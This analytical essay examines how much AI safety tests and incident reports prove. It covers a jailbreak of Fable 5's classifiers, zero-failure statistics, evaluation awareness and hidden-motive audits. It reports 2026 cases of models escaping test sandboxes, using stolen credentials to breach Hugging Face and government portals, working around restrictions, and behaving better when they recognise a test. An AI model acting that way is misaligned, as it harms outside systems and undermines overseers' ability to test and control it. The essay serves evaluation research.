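The government's position does not depend on the disputed statement, though. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If so, what the model can do without its classifiers matters more than what got past them once. Weaker models can find the same flaws, so this output was of little use to an attacker, but the same method might also let through output that is more useful.

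One way to settle the question would be to try the bypass on tasks that only a model of Mythos's ability can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements come from Anthropic, which had a product to restore, so they are weaker evidence than a report from CAISI would be.

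The finding affected six claims that someone might have made about Fable 5 in different ways:

| Claim about Fable 5 as released | Effect of the finding |
|---|---|
| Nobody can get past its safeguards | Refuted, though Anthropic had never claimed this |
| The safeguards stop everything Anthropic set them to stop | Refuted by Anthropic's own account |
| No tester has found a universal jailbreak | Stands on Anthropic's account, but would be false if the bypass opened the full cyber abilities |
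| Its safeguards are stronger than those of earlier models | Stands, since one bypass does not compare two models |
| It gives attackers nothing they cannot get from other models | Stands for the vulnerabilities in the report, which leaves other tasks open |
| It is safe for general use | Depends on the standard |

Anthropic had been careful about the first claim. Its launch announcement said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The announcement also reported that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests in an outside partner's tests, even when the testers used 30 published jailbreak techniques. The Amazon finding does not contradict that result either, but it shows how much the 30 techniques left untested.

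The claim "safe for general use" is harder to judge because Anthropic set no standard for it in the announcement. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". By that standard, the finding does little to undermine the claim. But Anthropic stated the standard only after the government had objected, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company had shown at launch that Fable met it.

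According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the officials insist on safeguards that nobody can bypass, which many security experts say no current model has. Anthropic objected that this standard would halt every new release in the industry. The officials could consistently reply that they apply it only to models at or above the level of Mythos, but companies would need to know in advance what that level is and how the government measures it.

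The order is poor evidence of how serious the bypass was, because officials also had complaints unrelated to how much Fable 5 had revealed to Amazon's researchers. President Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. People close to the company deny this and say that officials gave it no details and 90 minutes to withdraw the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

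The lifting of the controls on 30 June is no better evidence that the model was safe. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also committed to detecting and addressing security risks proactively, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds promises to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which of the changes had persuaded officials.

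The 99% figure concerns one technique that Anthropic had studied for two weeks, so it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet. The new classifier also blocks more harmless work, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints about coding tasks and basic biology questions. The product that returned on 1 July therefore had a different configuration from the one released on 9 June, so a test result for "Fable 5" should include the date of the test.

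Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. With such a scale, a developer could claim that a model has no known jailbreak above a certain score, and everyone would know beforehand what would refute the claim. The companies writing the scale would have their own models graded by it, so an outside body should probably help set the thresholds.

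### The incidents of 2026

The Fable 5 failure required somebody to try to get past its safeguards. In several other failures during 2026, models acted on real systems in ways nobody had asked for.

The best-known failure is the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, the models inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their hacking challenge. They broke out of the test environment and used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to get into part of the platform's production systems. The incident refutes the claim that these models attack outsiders only when told to, and any claim that OpenAI's test environment could hold them. It doesn't refute claims about the public product's safeguards, because OpenAI had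 lowered the cyber safeguards for the test.

More cases followed, and by 16 October OpenAI had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

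Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It therefore did not accept the plausible defence that a model has not chosen to attack a real target if it believes the target is a dummy. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

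On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) calls the impact minimal, but Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026; CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026).

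These cases show that models from at least four developers have entered real systems without permission, so such conduct is neither purely hypothetical nor confined to one company. They do not show that every frontier model would do the same. They also do not show how often customers' agents do it, because many of the incidents happened in tests or inside the companies, sometimes with weakened safeguards.

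### The missing denominator

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing the number of runs. If OpenAI's 19 cases came from 100,000 comparable runs, the rate would be about 1 in 5,300. If they came from a billion, it would be about 1 in 53 million. The list of cases is compatible with both rates.

The number of failures is also uncertain, because it depends on what counts as one. In the spring and summer, OpenAI's agents used a German coding wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Those edits could count as one incident or thousands. Outside researchers then found that agents had used other sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports at least 12, while ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents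 did more than first thought*, relaying a Reuters report, gives ten. ITPro adds that the agents posted something closer to spam and did not hack the sites. A tally that counted each site as a "rogue AI incident" would give these posts the same weight as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Without denominators, comparisons between companies are unreliable as well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that looks harder and publishes more will have more entries, and one that publishes nothing will have none, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models cause seven-eighths of all such incidents. METR also warns that public accounts often contain so little information that it is hard to judge how serious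 an incident was.

Developers could fix much of this by publishing, with each batch of incidents, how many runs they searched, how they searched them, and how many known failures their method missed in testing. AISI can report the percentage of runs in which each model tried to cheat on its cyber tests because it knows how many runs it made. Counting is harder for agents in daily use, but a developer could review a random sample of sessions and report the rate of incidents in it.

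Late disclosure makes the count still less reliable:

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | OpenAI acknowledged its role about a week later |
| Use of a German wiki as a message board | From mid-May | Early September, through outside researchers |
| Breach of the Australian Medicare portal | June | The government learned of it in September |
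| False tip about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police site | July | After about two months |

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip, which the police marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) covers the case, in which the police called the delay "unacceptable". Even the prompt acknowledgement of the Hugging Face attack left much unexplained. OpenAI and two independent firms published their technical reports on 26 August, but according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

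On 1 August, the public knew of no breach of a government system by an OpenAI agent, although the Medicare breach had happened in June. When disclosure takes two or three months, the absence of reported incidents is very weak evidence that a model on sale for eight weeks is safe.

Some incidents might never have become public. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the incident quiet for weeks. The company later said that it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", and that it was past time to define standards for reporting such incidents. One published example proves that a kind of failure exists, but if a developer leaves out similar cases, nobody outside the company can tell how often it happens.

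## What a test with no failures shows

Unlike most incident reports, a test has a known number of runs, so testers can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate even when they have seen no failures. That limit is always above zero. For example, a model that fails on 1 request in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 test prompts without failing.

### From zero failures to an upper bound

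Suppose that a model fails on each request with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that a failure on one request makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The model gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

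AdvBench is a public collection of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of refusing them all.

When n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the equation reduces to np = 3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, where they note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled conversations.

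| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent given to patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the standard agent, so 167 patients without a reaction are too few to show that the new agent is as safe. Surgeons have also read too much into their own clean records. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons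 who were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations.

Showing an improvement takes far fewer trials without a failure when failures were common before. GPT-5.6 Sol went for honeypots in 56% of tests. A model with the same rate would have only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of avoiding them in all ten of ten independent runs.

The 95% means that testers who always calculate their bounds this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time. The chance that a particular model's failure rate is below its bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the model before the test.

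### Five models and ten million requests

Testers can also choose a failure rate and calculate how many trials without a failure would rule it out at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The chance that at least one reported bound is wrong rises with the number of models tested. If five models each failed on 1% of requests, the chance that at least one would show no failures in 299 trials is about 22%. To have 95% confidence in all five bounds together, testers can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the models, a method called a Bonferroni correction. Each model then gets 1%, and solving 0.99^n = 0.01 gives 459 clean trials per model, or 2,295 in total.

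There is an exception if the testers commit in advance to a single claim, that all five models have failure rates below 1%, and to saying nothing about any model unless all five pass without a failure. In that case, 299 trials per model are enough, because the claim can be false only if a model with a failure rate of 1% or more passes its own test, which happens less than 5% of the time. If the testers instead report that four of the five passed, 299 trials per model are no longer enough.

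Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high for a popular product. If a product received ten million relevant requests a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 failures a day, and testers would need about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a higher rate. The 0.57% bound from 520 prompts would allow up to about 57,000 failures a day. Whether 100 failures a day are acceptable depends on how harmful they are, since 100 usable sets of instructions for a nerve agent would be a disaster, unlike 100 rude replies.

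### When ten prompts are worth less than ten

Test sets often contain many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so extra versions add less information than new requests would. Statisticians use the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, to measure how similar results are within each group of versions. It is 1 if results within a group are always identical and 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups. With m prompts per group, the "design effect" is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

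Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the prompts give as much information as about 95 independent ones. Using 95 instead of 520 in the formula raises the bound from 0.57% to about 3%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that testers report the effective sample size but warns against using it in the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure rate. For ρ = 0.5, the probability that a group of ten contains no failures is then (1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)…(1 − p/10). Raising this product to the power of 52 and setting it equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 2%. In this example, the shortcut makes the bound somewhat too high, but ignoring the groups makes it more than three times too low.

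Developers seldom publish the numbers needed to make this correction. Kaur looked at nine developer documents, including system cards and technical reports, and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. It was in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts, so the 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies to prompts. Users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the failure rate per response.

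Sampling each prompt only once can also hide failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The percentages would probably differ for frontier models, but users can repeat refused requests to those models too.

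The number of answers needed per prompt depends on how rare the failure is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds that estimates stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 answers. That is enough for common failures, but the estimate for a rare failure can stabilize at zero even though the model sometimes fails. If a model gives 50 answers to a prompt without failing, its failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 5.8%.

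### Requests and failures outside the test

Even when trials are perfectly independent, their results apply only to requests like the ones tested. Suppose 5% of real requests are in languages the test left out. The model could fail on all of them and still refuse all 520 prompts, so the bound on its overall failure rate is about 5.5%, almost ten times the original figure. If nobody knows how the test prompts relate to real requests, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

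Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. She points out that the messages represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none. Attackers also look for whatever works, so a model can have a low failure rate on randomly chosen prompts and a high one on the prompts that attackers share a month later.

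Scoring errors also loosen the bound. If the grader, often another AI model, detects only 80% of failures, testers have to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.72%. Extra trials will not help if the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, or if the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. A developer can also spoil a test by training the model on the prompts it failed and then running them again. The model may then produce no failures, but that result would be very weak evidence of how it responds to other prompts.

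### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

An upper bound does not show how likely the model is to be safe. To estimate that, a reader has to choose prior odds that the model is unsafe and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

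Kaur compares an unsafe model that fails at rate p with an acceptable one that fails half as often. For a test with no failures on n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. The table applies her formulas to 520 independent prompts and a reader who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Expected failures if unsafe | Probability of "unsafe" after no failures | Probability of "unsafe" after exactly one failure |
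|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.052 | 49% | 66% |
| 0.001% | 0.0052 | Just under 50% | 67% |

In the top row, the unsafe model would fail about five times on average, so a test with no failures should make the reader much more confident that the model is safe. In the bottom row, both models would almost certainly pass, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

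Kaur calculates that, for a test of this size, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%. The clean result is stronger above that rate and weaker below it. This is correct but easy to misread, because once the unsafe rate exceeds about 0.27%, one failure in 520 is also evidence that the model is acceptable. An unsafe model would probably have failed more often. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

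When failure rates are low, one failure at most doubles the odds that a model is unsafe, because Kaur's unsafe model fails only twice as often as her acceptable one. But if the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one reproduced failure is nearly conclusive, however rare such failures are.

The same formula shows when testing more prompts stops being a realistic answer. Let N be the largest number of trials that testers can afford, r the acceptable failure rate as a fraction of the unsafe one, and τ the likelihood ratio that they want a clean result to reach. The lowest unsafe rate for which a clean result can reach it is approximately

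−ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and a modest aim of halving the odds (τ = 0.5), this is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the dangerous rate is lower than that, any clean result within the budget will cut the odds that the model is unsafe by less than half.

Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want those odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

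The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and some tests already exceed it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's models, using another model as the grader. But a tenfold larger budget lowers the boundary only tenfold, and tests in which experts spend hours on each attempt will not come close to 100,000 trials.

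Kaur's calculation also leaves the reader to choose the prior odds, which matter a great deal when there are no failures to count. In Winkler and colleagues' contrast agent example, an analyst who expects the new agent to resemble the old one, and is 95% sure beforehand that its rate is below 0.75%, should be 95% sure after 167 clean cases that it is below 0.11%. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. Several standard priors are meant to be neutral, but with the same data they can give limits anywhere from close to zero to 1.8%. A developer could likewise argue that a new model probably resembles its predecessor, but would have to defend that assumption, since new models often have new abilities.

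An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. The newborn daughter of one of the article's authors was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the article's best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the disorder look less likely. A company could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm in testing. If it uses the upper bound as the false-alarm rate, it will be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

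### Why an attack success rate is not enough

A few attempts by a skilled red team can provide more evidence than thousands of benchmark prompts, if the team's methods succeed against unsafe models and fail against safe ones. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ for the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of one unsuccessful campaign is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

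In her invented examples, a campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 has a ratio of 1/9 when it finds nothing. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if the unsafe rate were 0.1%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five campaigns that find nothing are slightly weaker evidence than one with q₀ = 0.1. If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the campaign provides no evidence, even though it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models.

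An attack success rate is therefore not evidence by itself, because it leaves out q₀, the chance that the attack succeeds against an acceptable model. This can happen when the scoring rule is too strict, for example if it counts a summary of a school chemistry textbook as dangerous help. Measuring q₀ is difficult because testers need a model that they already have good reason to consider acceptable.

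Testers also have to count each campaign, rather than each message, as a trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, each adapted to the previous reply, that is one trial. Counting it as 100 trials would make an unsuccessful campaign look like far stronger evidence of safety than it is.

### Eight test suites and what their size allows

Kaur applied her calculations to eight widely used test suites without running any models on them. She took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit shows the most that a result with no failures on each suite could prove.

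Seven of the eight benchmarks have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. None can rule out a 0.1% rate, which takes almost 3,000 prompts, because the largest has 2,100. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than setting a bound on one model's rate. Suppose the older model fails on 1% of prompts and the newer one on 0.5%. AdvBench would detect this improvement only 23% of the time, and HarmBench only 19%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

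Two of the suites do not measure harmful answers. The XSTest prompts that Kaur counts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. She includes both because people cite them to support the same kind of safety claim. Her complaint about that use is reasonable, but a clean result on either suite would be little evidence about whether a model gives dangerous help, however many prompts the suite contained.

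### Testing for absence

A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can record some successes or none. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) describes a method that covers both cases. Testers choose a threshold success rate in advance and conclude that the model's true rate is lower only if so few successes would be very improbable with a true rate at or above the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

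Allowing a few failures makes a test less likely to reject a good model, but it requires more trials. With a threshold of 1% and no failures allowed, 299 trials are enough, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still fail the test about 26% of the time. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials, and the same model fails only about 8% of the time. Testers have to choose the rule before they start, because a team that plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 473 has given the model two chances to pass.

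A sequential test lets testers look at the results as they arrive without this problem. They update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it crosses one of two limits set at the start, one for "absent" and one for "not shown to be absent". A sequential test with roughly the same error rates as the 473-trial plan could stop after about 320 clean trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report needing up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability really is absent. That helps when each trial takes an expert a day, but it does not make rates of 1 in 100,000 much easier to test.

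### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Researchers have tried to get around the sample-size problem by measuring how close a model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates an "elicitation probability" for each prompt, the chance that a randomly sampled answer will show the bad behaviour. Two prompts that both get refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities, say 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. The riskiest prompts matter most, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones.

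The method transforms the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, fits a line through them, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. That gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. The method can therefore predict probabilities far higher than any measured in the test.

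Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, and real attackers would not limit themselves to that source.

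Later methods, such as the importance sampling used by Angell and colleagues, estimate rare failures more directly. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only use the public product cannot apply it. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording can change a prompt's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

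*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. It starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction that produces the worst answers, generates variations of those, and repeats with a stricter standard. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent about 1 in 1,000 of the original population. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but the behaviour tested was extremely long answers, which are more expensive than dangerous. The method also requires failures that come in degrees, because otherwise the early rounds have nothing to select for. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often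 the behaviour occurs in real use.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. They count failures in the replacements to forecast how often the model will fail in use, then check the forecast after release. For GPT-5.4 they also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their review of real conversations found none. A test that finds no failures, has a stated detection limit and is checked against later events is much better evidence than most developers offer.

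Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. On average, they were no more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model, but they were more accurate for the behaviours whose rates changed most.

One forecast put the rate of "calculator hacking" at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have corrected. Forecasts from public data have a similar weakness. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected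 with agents than for other behaviours.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about 30 million conversations without one.

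## Checking whether the test could have found the failure

A larger sample does not help if the test could not have shown the failure. One way to check is to try the test on a model with a known fault. Anthropic did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It trained a version of an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to have a hidden motive, then had an AI agent audit it without access to the training data. With a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without that tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other ways to inspect the model's internals.

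Suppose the same auditor examines another model and finds nothing. If it has a 15% chance of finding a hidden motive that exists, and never reports one that doesn't, this clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.85. A reader who thought a hidden motive 50% likely before the audit should still think it 46% likely. The exercise behind the 15% figure was hard because the auditor had to identify the single motive behind dozens of odd habits, and it may have noticed much more often that something was wrong. Usually nobody has measured a test's chance of finding the failure, so readers have to judge it from how the testers worked and how the model behaved.

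### Abilities the testers did not bring out

In the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. More trials with the first setup would have measured the 5% rate more precisely but would not have shown that the model could reach 71%.

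Barnett and Thiergart used this case in December 2024 to argue that tests set a lower limit on a model's abilities, never an upper one. A model may fail only because the testers had poor tools, and nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, is complete. A model that fails at every part of a dangerous task might also pick up the missing skills from material a user gives it. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models, trained to work as agents, might depend less on scaffolding, though they called that prediction very uncertain.

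The usual reply is that testers of misuse only need to find more than an attacker would, not everything a model can do. Developers can give them advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version alongside the final one, and AISI tested the Astra models without their cyber safeguards. If skilled testers can't get dangerous help from such a version, an amateur using the public product probably can't either.

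Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, with conditions. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or the developer publishes them, attackers can remove the refusals and retrain the model too. A state may also have better experts than the testers, and outsiders cannot easily find out because the relevant information is secret.

The reply is much weaker when the worry is a model acting on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out, or it might "sandbag" (underperform on purpose). Training a model on the task can counter sandbagging when people have examples to train on, such as known software flaws, but they have no examples of the kinds of attack that no human has thought of.

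"Evaluations cannot set upper limits" is therefore right about everything a model could ever do, but testers can still make a useful claim of the limited kind that Watkins recommended. They can report that three experts did not get a working attack in two weeks, using a version of the model that did not refuse requests and had been trained further on similar tasks. That is good evidence about attackers with fewer resources. A statement that the model "lacks the capability" omits how hard the testers tried, and a reader who can't find that out should treat the result as a lower limit on the model's capability.

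### Models that recognise a test

Even a thorough test can give a misleading result if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is easiest to see when a model writes in its chain of thought that a scenario looks artificial, but a model may also represent this internally without writing it down.

Anthropic's translation tool, the natural language autoencoder, is one way to look for recognition that a model doesn't put in writing. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a short text. The second produces a reconstruction of the snapshot from that text alone, and training rewards texts that make the reconstruction accurate. In Claude Opus 4.6, the texts showed signs that the model recognized a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench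 Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. They showed the same signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned a test in writing during those runs. The signs appeared in fewer than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one of the resulting texts referred to a test, so sampling 20 or 200 tokens would have given a different figure. The tool's output can also include false details. In a control group of 50 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, so the researchers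 treat about 4% as background noise. The tool can also miss cases where the model recognizes a test. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it might be being tested.

The researchers showed that the measure moves in the right direction. It rose when they pushed the model's internal activity towards a state associated with being tested and fell when they pushed the other way, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing one test with another. The contrast between 26% and under 1% is good evidence that Opus 4.6 distinguishes SWE-bench from ordinary use, but it does not show that the model "knew" it was in a test 26% of the time.

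A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research studied this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's older model o3 in tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated. In another set of runs, inserting such reasoning reduced covert actions from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are evidence that recognizing the test caused the model to behave better in the unedited tests than it otherwise would have.

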